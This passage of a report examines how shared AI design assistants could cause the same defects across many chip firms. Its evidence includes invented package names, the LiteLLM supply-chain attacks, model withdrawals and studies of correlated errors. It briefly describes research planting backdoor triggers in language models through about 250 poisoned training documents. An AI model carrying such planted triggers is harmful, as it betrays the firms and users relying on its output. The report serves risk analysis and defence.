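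So far attackers have made little use of this opportunity. Someone registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. Packages under at least 23 other names that the models suggested had contained malware before the registries removed it.

Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from 30 April to 7 November 2026. Strangers registered about 1% of the published names and about 1% of the unpublished ones, but the groups were so small that the comparison could have detected only a large effect. The registries also block many names, and outsiders could register only 53 of those on an earlier, longer version of the list.

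Predictable weaknesses in the code itself can help an attacker in the same way. Someone who knows which assistant a firm used can have the same model write sample applications, scan them for weaknesses, and look for the same ones in the firm's product. Kordonsky and colleagues found that about 20 sample projects gave nearly the full benefit. The attacker needs to do this only once per model, and can then use the results against every firm that uses that model.

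This route reaches chip firms mainly through their scripts. Engineers use Python scripts, which an assistant can easily write, to start simulations, sort test results and prepare files for the layout tools. A malicious package on an engineer's machine could copy a design or change a file before tape-out. Circuit code is less exposed, because chip designers do not normally install Verilog from a public registry.

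### Updates that reach everyone at once

A vendor can change what an assistant produces for all its customers on the same day. Suppose a new model version incorrectly implements one rarely used command in a memory standard. Every project that reaches that part of the design while the version is in use gets the error, but a project that finished that part a month earlier does not. The defective chips would come from many firms, but the faulty part of each would have been designed in the same few weeks.

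Customers may not learn that a model has changed. DeepSeek's public service does not let them fix a model version. Churilov requested a model under a general name that was supposed to mean V3.2, but some responses in the same period were labeled as coming from a newer model. The model may have changed during the experiment or shortly after it. If a researcher who logs every response can't be certain which model answered, an engineer at a chip firm is unlikely to know.

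Vendors also limit their models on purpose. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed hidden restrictions in June after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". A hidden restriction with a smaller effect, for example on one kind of circuit, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The clearest measurements come from LiteLLM's (2026) reports on its own faults. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from a firm's programs to many AI companies' models. Two versions released in July rearranged the instructions in requests that Claude Code sent through Amazon's cloud, so Claude could no longer reuse most of the text it had already processed in a session. Among the customers who reported the problem, the share of text reused fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily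 spending rose two- to threefold.

The fault lasted six days. The answers stayed correct, so it showed up only in the bills and the statistics on reused text. An update that made the answers slightly worse would not have shown up in either, and each customer might have blamed its own engineers' requests.

The July fault also had more than one source. LiteLLM traced the trigger to a poorly documented change in how new Claude models and Claude Code handle instructions. A firm can therefore keep its own software unchanged, study its supplier's release notes, and still receive a fault caused by the interaction between two other companies' products.

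In September, LiteLLM had a fault that most of its users didn't see. A one-line change in August had made the software use more and more memory, but only if a model provider kept failing while a database called Redis was also unreachable. One customer met both conditions, and its service crashed dozens of times over two days. Every copy of that version had the defect. A flawed circuit copied by ten firms could behave the same way, so that one firm's customers find the fault while the other nine firms' chips seem to work.

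Chip firms usually freeze the versions of their conventional tools for the length of a project, which gives them some protection. They may not be able to do the same with an assistant that runs on a vendor's servers.

### Tampering with training data or a shared component

An attacker can reach many firms without breaking into each one by altering something they all use, such as the training data behind a model. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a hidden trigger. About the same number worked on models with 600 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and on models with 13 billion. The experiment shows that the size of the training data is a poor defence, but it does not show that someone could plant a subtle circuit flaw as easily, because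 the trigger only made the models write nonsense.

In chip design, a fault planted in public code could pass to a foundation model trained on that code, then to the agents that several vendors build on the model, and then to their customers. A vendor that trains the model further on chip designs might remove the planted behaviour or unknowingly leave it in place. The shared fault could also come from a model's own training going badly wrong, with no outsider involved.

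Attackers have already tampered with a shared component on a large scale. LiteLLM suffered two such attacks in 2026.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | Credentials from an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner | A key that LiteLLM had exposed in May and not cancelled |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count | About 2 hours |
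| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |

The March attack spread so quickly because many firms install the newest version of LiteLLM automatically. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) calculates how common this is from download counts. Users normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute, so they would have installed it about 260,000 times while the malicious versions were available. They downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times, so between 40 and 50% of installations must have fetched the newest version. Firms whose settings specified an older version did not receive the malware.

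Other firms received LiteLLM without choosing it. SOCRadar, a security company, lists several popular AI frameworks that install it as a component. A dependency map that records only the tools a firm bought would have omitted it.

The malware searched each machine for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026), one security firm found an archive of stolen data from 2,488 business domains. Another estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated processes for building and testing software. Estimates of the scale vary considerably, and estimates of how long the malicious versions were available range from 40 minutes to more than six hours.

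LiteLLM may not have been the main cause. SOCRadar found that 95% of the affected organisations were already in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. It traced the exposure to a five-day campaign that began with Trivy, a tool firms had installed to find security problems. Trivy's access to their build systems made it useful to the attackers. Chip firms likewise give their checking tools access to complete designs.

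LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March, and its *Security Update* (2026) describes isolated environments and stronger security gates, but the October attack still succeeded. According to LiteLLM's later reports, the company's own release system built, signed and published the malicious version. The signature was valid because a signature proves only where a package came from. Certification by a chip manufacturer would have a similar weakness if someone altered a tool before the manufacturer tested it and the change did not affect the test circuits.

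Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attackers were trying stolen cloud passwords within about four and a half hours of publishing the October version. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

Both attacks were meant to steal credentials, and nobody has reported altered designs. But a gateway also handles models' answers, so a tampered version could in principle change code on its way to the engineer. That would be harder to notice than theft, because nothing would leave the firm's network.

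### Sudden loss of the tool

Losing a design tool can lead to defects in chips only through how its users respond, and the danger is greater if they all respond the same way.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control powers, according to Fortune (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to ensure it complied.

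The government acted because it believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a reason unrelated to the customers' work. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that it had turned up only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. On 30 June the company announced that the department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (Willison, 2026). The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

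Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. In *Anthropic Pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, one developer describes moving the work to Opus 4.8, a less powerful Claude model. One account isn't enough to tell what most customers did, but anyone who wanted to stay with Anthropic had the same few alternatives.

If a hundred firms lose the same model and most switch to the same replacement, those firms all take on the replacement's tendencies in the same week, and in a hurry. An engineer who has spent months learning where the old model tends to go wrong must start again with the new one, perhaps shortly before tape-out. When the new model finishes work the old one began, it may also misinterpret a decision that the old one didn't record. An 18-month project can probably recover from a 19-day gap in its early stages, but a firm in the last month before tape-out might skip checks to meet its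 date.

Chip designers had faced a similar problem a year earlier. In late May 2025 the US government told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell EDA software to customers in China, and it dropped the requirement in early July. Siemens is German, but its EDA business grew out of an American firm. A Chinese chip designer that had divided its work among the three vendors faced the same restriction with all of them. A dependency map lists these vendors as three separate entries, so it also needs to show which government can cut off each supplier.

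The two withdrawals differ in whether customers could keep using the models. Anthropic's models run on servers that the company or its cloud partners control, so customers lost access as soon as Anthropic switched them off. A firm that keeps an open model such as Nemotron on its own computers can keep using its copy, although it may lose updates and support.

### What a confirmed case would require

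To confirm that an AI assistant caused a common-mode failure, an investigator would need the same defect in products from at least two firms and records tracing both copies to that assistant. None of these incidents meets that standard. The LiteLLM attacks and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models affected many firms at once, but nobody has shown that they left a shared defect in finished products. The studies of learned habits and invented packages examined code straight from the models, before any firm had reviewed or sold it. Kahn and Hastings note that reports of company breaches caused by AI-written code of any kind remain limited.

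The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that the risk is small. Agents began to carry out whole chip projects only in 2026, so most of the chips they help design have not reached customers yet. A firm that finds a flaw in its own code normally fixes it without publishing the details, and it has no reason to ask whether a competitor has the same one. Another possible reason is that firms are catching most shared mistakes in testing before release.

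If confirmed cases appear, the first will probably be in web software rather than chips. New web code can reach customers within days, and outsiders can scan thousands of sites for the same weakness without permission. In chips, the first sign might be two manufacturers publishing nearly identical lists of known faults a few months apart.

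## Testing whether separately made designs fail together

If two chip makers publish nearly identical lists of faults, they may have used the same assistant. They may also have attempted the same difficult circuit, since people working independently often make the same mistakes. An investigator therefore needs to know how often separately made designs fail together without a shared assistant, and how much sharing one raises that rate.

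N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s, led software engineers to study whether separately made designs fail together. In this method, several teams each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This helps only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. The theory and experiments that grew out of N-version programming also apply to rival firms' chips, even though nobody takes a majority vote among them.

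### Why separate work can fail in the same places

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why keeping programmers apart is not enough to make their programs fail independently. Suppose many programmers, or many runs of an AI assistant, each produce a version of the same program. For each input x, let d(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. That chance is near zero for easy inputs and higher for difficult ones, such as boundary cases that people tend to forget.

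Now give the same input to two randomly chosen versions. Neither author influenced the other, so the chance that both fail on x is d(x) × d(x). The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of this product over all the inputs the program will meet. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how much the quantity varies:

P(both fail) = (mean of d)² + variance of d

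An engineer who assumes that the versions fail independently keeps the squared mean but leaves out the variance. Unless every input is equally hard, the variance is positive and the engineer underestimates how often the versions fail together.

Suppose d, the chance that a version fails on a given input, is 0.1 for 1% of inputs and zero for the rest. A typical version then fails on 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of inputs, or one in a thousand. If two versions failed independently, they would both fail on 0.001² of inputs, or one in a million. The model gives 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. On a random input, the second version has a 0.1% chance of failing. If the first version has failed on that input, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version's chance of failing rises to 10%.

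The more the failures concentrate on a few inputs, the worse this gets, even if the average stays the same:

| Where versions fail | Average failure rate of one version | Chance that two versions fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% fail on every input | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% fail on 1% of inputs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All fail on 0.1% of inputs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

An assistant that writes the same faulty memory buffer for every customer matches the last row.

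In the example with 10%, a majority vote still helps, but much less than it would if failures were independent. A single version fails on 10 inputs in 10,000 and a vote of three fails on 2.8, compared with 0.03 for a vote of three with independent failures. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a similar case in which a single version failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, whereas five would have been enough if failures were independent. If more than half of all versions fail on some input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

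### Versions made by different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions made in different ways. The two methods could be two programming languages, two AI models, or an AI model and a human team. Each method has its own pattern of hard inputs, d_A and d_B, and the formula becomes:

P(both fail) = (mean of d_A) × (mean of d_B) + covariance of d_A and d_B

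The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose each method fails 10% of the time on its own hard 1% of inputs and never on the rest. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, two versions, one from each method, fail together on one input in 10,000, as before. If half of the hard inputs are the same, they fail together on one in 20,000. If none are, they never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

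Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The covariance was positive in data from actual programmers, and the one negative result came from a rather contrived experiment with planted errors. They also warn that a second method can do harm if it is much less reliable than the first. A firm that replaces one of two good versions with a poor but different one may have more joint failures.

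### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

N-version programming was already in use before anyone properly tested its main assumption, that separately written programs fail independently. Two different programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

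Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs, and a carefully checked program supplied the right answers. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no results was wrong.

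Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer in close cases when the computer rounds. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. A common teacher does not explain the shared faults either, since the ones they first analysed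 all involved students from both universities.

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the method as a whole development process, with rules that isolate the teams and control their communication. The critics argued that the student project was too small and too casual to count by that standard. They also said their own six-version experiment had found very few identical faults.

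Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, whose tests may have been harder. The six-version study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, and two different faults can cause failures on the same input. One of the critics had worked on a NASA experiment with 20 versions, developed much as the critics recommended, which also found that failures were not independent.

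Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument on the statistical question. The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code do not represent industry, but nobody had shown that professionals would make fewer shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggested that student programs might even vary more than professional ones.

In the critics' own study, the 82 faults found before acceptance included one identical pair. Tests after acceptance found five more faults, two of them identical. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves the mistakes that programmers share with each other and with the people who write the tests. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines mathematically how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions more alike.

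Voting still helped. In the student experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% for one version to 0.004% for a vote of three, and in the NASA experiment it fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. But as Littlewood and colleagues point out, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### The same missile program, written by coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 configurations. Each received the original specification word for word and 15 worked examples, but no advice on how to solve the problem. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve never produced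 the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers.

The 48 versions then ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 of them, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Most of that 115 comes from one very poor version, which failed on 10,469 inputs and so would have overlapped with others by chance. The gap is much wider within a single language. For example, at least two of the 17 Rust versions failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about five expected. Shape of Code recounted the failures by language and got slightly different totals, but the gap was just as clear.

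The published totals exactly match a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions, including the very poor one, failed on the same 419 inputs and two others failed together on about ten more. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, d would be 18/48, or 0.375, on those 419 inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else. Twenty-seven versions never failed.

Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three versions, 17,296 in all, and took each group's majority answer. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful.

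The drop from 387 to 131 overstates the benefit of voting, because much of it comes from outvoting the one very poor version. The other 47 versions average 173 failures each, and groups of three drawn from them would average about 123. Seventeen of the 47 fail on the 419 shared inputs, as does the very poor version. Voting does not help on those inputs when at least two of the three versions are among these 18, as in 31% of the groups drawn from all 48. A vote therefore protects much better against one bad version than against a common mistake.

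### What language, agent and model changed

Writing the program in another language did little to keep versions from failing together, because changing the language does not correct a wrong formula. Of the 761 pairs of versions in different languages, 615 included a version that never failed. In 81 of the remaining 146 pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

Using different agents helped slightly. Among pairs from different agents in which both versions had failures, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 (65%) from the same agent. Each agent ran its own list of models, so changing the agent also changed the model, and the study reports no separate result for models. None of the 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input, which is one sign that the choice of agent and model matters a good deal.

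The largest shared fault was a geometric error in two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is very large, while the smallest one that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two.

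Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Two conditions about angles are a fair example of ambiguity, because the text allows two ways to measure the angle that give different results after rounding in very close cases. The circle fault looks more like a mistake about hard geometry, like those the students made, and clearer wording might not prevent it.

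Another limit is that the experiment ran each configuration only once, so it can't show how much one model's answers vary from run to run. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models could have seen it, or solutions to it, in training.

### Twelve models and 224 contest problems

One missile program is a narrow basis for general conclusions. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming contest problems. Twelve models each wrote five solutions per problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, about 200,000 programs in all. The researchers discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, which included both ordinary inputs and edge cases such as the largest input allowed.

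For each pair of programs they compared the number of shared failures with the number that chance would produce:

expected shared failures = (failures of A × failures of B) / number of tests

Suppose design A fails 6 of 30 tests, design B fails 5, and they share four of those failures. If the failures were independent, the designs would share one on average. The researchers divide the excess of three by the typical size of chance variation, here 0.83, which gives a score of 3.6. Independent designs score zero on average and seldom score above 2.

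The average score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases. Pairs from different models scored only 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model on ordinary inputs and 0.78 lower on edge cases, so most of the overlap remains when the model changes. Some of it must come from the problems, because a hard test is hard for almost any programmer. Eckhardt and Lee's model describes this mechanism, which would operate even in an industry with no shared assistant.

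A more practical measure is the fraction of the expected reliability gain that majority voting actually achieved. The researchers calculated the expected gain by assuming that failures were independent.

| Versions in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
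| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The choice of model matters most. If one model writes every version, the vote achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain, and going from three versions to five doesn't help. Rewording the prompt for the same model makes little difference, so a firm's own prompts are unlikely to set its designs apart.

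Even the mixed votes raised the share of fully correct answers only from 88% to 91% with five versions. The gain depended on which models were mixed. Five-version votes that combined GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, with Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.69 of the possible gain. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which was right 98% of the time on its own. The best combination that included it reached 97%.

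The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs to see what went wrong. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using a grid's overall size and ignoring how its values were arranged. A test that compares only failures would count many of those programs as different, so the true overlap in causes is probably larger than the scores indicate.

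These figures do not transfer directly to current design work. The twelve models did not include the largest ones available, and the study excluded problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. Stronger models overlapped less with other models, but repeated answers from the same strong model still failed together.

### How to repeat the test

An engineer could run a similar test on a design assistant in eight steps.

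1. Choose a small component with a clear specification and a trusted way to calculate the right output. A communication block or a sensor check would do.
2. Have each model write the component several times in separate sessions. Record the exact model version, the agent and the prompt. If possible, include versions by human engineers who did not use an assistant.
3. Remove versions that fail a short acceptance test. Use different random cases for each version, as Knight and Leveson did, because a common set would filter out the shared faults that the test is meant to find.
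4. Run all remaining versions on the same large set of inputs, chosen to resemble real use. Run edge cases as a separate set.
5. Record a pass or a failure for every version on every input.
6. For each pair, multiply the two failure counts, divide by the number of inputs and compare the result with the failures they actually share.
7. Compare the excess for pairs from the same model, pairs from different models and pairs of human versions.
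8. Read the code behind the shared failures and group them by cause.

Step 7 matters most to an investigator who suspects a shared assistant. If failures overlap as much between pairs of human versions as between pairs from the same model, the assistant adds little to the overlap and the component is simply difficult. The two 2026 studies had no newly written human versions, so they can't show whether joint failures are more common with AI assistants than with human teams.

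The test also needs many inputs. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that an engineer must see about 4,600 inputs in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that one program fails on fewer than one input in a thousand. Joint failures are rarer than single ones, so testing for them takes even more inputs. Better models make the test harder to run, because two versions that never fail provide no evidence about whether their failures would coincide. The engineer then has to find harder components or concentrate on edge cases.

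### How far small programs speak for whole products

The students' programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, while a modern car or chip involves millions. Knight and Leveson noted that many faults in large systems arise where components connect, which a small program can't show. But engineers rarely duplicate a whole system. They are more likely to duplicate the few functions that could do the most damage, and those may be about the size of the test programs.

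Nogueira and colleagues argue that contest problems are close to a best case for independence because each has one correct answer and an unambiguous description, while real requirements leave gaps that several teams may fill in the same wrong way. That is plausible for versions of one product, but competing firms normally write their own specifications and so have fewer chances to make an identical mistake.

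The exceptions are the parts that follow a public standard. Ten firms that implement the same memory interface or RISC-V instruction are in much the same position as the 27 students, since each firm interprets the same document separately. The studies therefore apply more to standard blocks than to the parts of a chip that make it different from its rivals. Standard blocks are probably the best place to look for joint failures across an industry.

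Firms also test far more than the experimenters did, and a thorough check against the standard could catch the circle-type mistake in all ten products. The experimenters measured overlaps in designs that had been only lightly screened after leaving the assistant. Overlaps in finished products should be lower only if the extra tests find shared faults as easily as individual ones.

### Evidence from hardware code

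Engineers call the Verilog they write before synthesis register-transfer level (RTL) code. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) tested 17 models on 156 RTL coding problems. No single model solved more than 148, and all 17 together solved 150. Based on this result, the paper suggests that a mixture of models could nearly eliminate functional failures.

However, in the same results, the best model left eight problems unsolved, and every other model also failed on six of them. Combining the models would therefore solve at most two more problems than the best model alone, and only if someone could recognise the right answer. A majority vote might reject a correct circuit that only one or two models had found. These six failures do not prove that the models share a habit, because the problems may be very hard, or their descriptions or tests may be faulty.

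AI models also make different errors in circuit code than people do. *EstRTL* (2026) examined the mistakes of four models on 156 tasks and judged that, on average, 49% were obvious mistakes that a human hardware engineer would be very unlikely to make. The most common errors affected only one or two lines. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, different things seem to be difficult for models and engineers, which is a good reason to have a person review the code. The other half of the mistakes are more worrying because a reviewer might make them too.

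*Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) sorted 306 faulty designs by cause. Some faults came from gaps in the model's specialised knowledge of circuit code, and others from misreading the specification. Larger models and training on circuit code reduced the knowledge gaps. If misreadings decline more slowly, they will make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and several firms working from the same standard could end up with the same misreading.

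These studies count errors by problem, so their totals do not show whether two circuits fail on the same inputs. The eight steps would work for hardware if each test were a whole sequence of inputs, because a circuit's output can depend on earlier inputs. Littlewood and colleagues similarly treat a series of sensor readings as a single demand on a safety system. For a processor, a tester could generate random instruction sequences and take the right answers from Spike, the simulator used to check the *Design Conductor* processor. Simulating a circuit takes much longer than running a small program, so a million sequences would take a lot of computing time. The test would also miss faults that enter during layout, such as a signal that arrives too late.

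## Judging whether a second vendor adds independence

A chip firm worried about its design assistant's blind spots can buy a second assistant from another vendor. An industry may get similar protection without planning it if its firms buy from different vendors. Both benefits depend on whether models from different companies make different mistakes. Most of the evidence on this comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from circuit design but easy to grade, so researchers can compare hundreds of models on the same questions.

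### The component-sharing hypothesis

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis that different organisations' systems will more often fail the same people if they are built from the same components, such as training data or a foundation model. Their main example was hiring, where an applicant whom one company's software wrongly rejects may be rejected everywhere.

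One way to measure how much systems' failures overlap is to divide the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. If three systems each fail 10% of people, independent errors would cause all three to fail the same person in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. If the observed rate is 1%, the ratio is 10. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap only as much as chance predicts.

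Systems trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers. Errors overlapped more when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the whole model. The models were small by current standards, but the result suggests that two vendors who both build on Nemotron may share fewer errors if each retrains it thoroughly on its own chip designs than if each only writes instructions for it.

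### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a much larger scale with two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer.

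| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed | 60% | 42% |
| Increase if both models come from the same company | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both have the same architecture | No data | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both are well above average in accuracy | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

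"Well above average" here means one standard deviation above, or roughly the top sixth of models. On Helm, two accurate models from different companies therefore agree on wrong answers much more often than two average models from the same company.

The observed rates are 27 and 30 points above chance, and buying from a different company removes only a small part of that excess. Even that small benefit may disappear if the vendors have an undisclosed connection. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, but so much overlap is hard to explain unless they have a common origin.

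Other tests also show a small advantage from changing vendor. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculated the correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. On a mixture of subjects, the correlation averaged 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

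Different models' errors also correlate outside multiple choice. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models that estimated unknown quantities also erred in the same direction on the same questions, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families.

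### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Counting only shared wrong answers discards most of the data. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that uses every question. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 1.3%, for a total of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than unrelated ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version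 uses the probability each model assigns to every option, but a buyer who sees only the answers can use this simpler one.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Because CAPA adjusts for accuracy, this means that the remaining mistakes become more alike as models improve. Design code may not follow this trend, since Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their programming test had less in common with other models.

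### Whether the questions are simply hard

Neither measure accounts for some questions being harder than others. In CAPA's baseline, unrelated models make errors on random questions, but real unrelated models tend to fail on hard ones, as the students did with the missile program. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts shared failures from differences in difficulty alone. Goel and colleagues checked and found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, but later researchers reached a different conclusion.

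In the working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) used records of 395 models on 27,842 questions and found a median CAPA of 0.498. Zinner then applied item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, and uses both to predict the chance of a right answer. After this adjustment, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018, practically zero.

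That result is weaker than it looks because CAPA and the adjusted correlation are different measures, so the drop from 0.498 to zero does not show how much of the agreement comes from question difficulty. Also, only about 4% of the possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to compare. In a new test with ten models and 1,500 fresh questions, Zinner still found a correlation of 0.068 between models of different families after the adjustment.

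*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) is the strongest work on the objection. Garg was also one of Kim's co-authors. Jo, Garg and Raghavan reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. Once they allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

Jo and colleagues then showed that adjusting for question difficulty can hide a shared blind spot. Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so the method infers it from how many models fail. If every model has the same blind spot, the method classifies the affected questions as hard and attributes the shared failures to difficulty instead of correlation. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared independent, although they probably share training data and architecture. The correlation appeared only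 when the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of the supposedly hard questions right. The same thing happened with 40 simple prediction programs of one type that the researchers had trained on the same income data.

In the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues also found two clusters of models that did not correspond to overall accuracy or to strength in particular subjects. The clusters seemed to reflect who built the models and what they built them from, which the researchers take as evidence of some real monoculture. The Helm data could not be used to tell whether models missed the same questions because the questions were hard or because the models shared a blind spot.

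Zinner's near-zero median has the same weakness, because its difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. Difficulty probably explains much of the raw agreement, so the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured does not measure the effect of shared components. But an adjusted figure of zero does not prove that vendors are independent either.

### Why common difficulty still matters to an industry

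A regulator who finds the same defect in ten firms' chips must organise the same recall whether the firms' AI assistants derive from a common model or all misapplied one confusing rule. But the cause affects the remedy, because changing vendors won't help if every model misapplies the rule.

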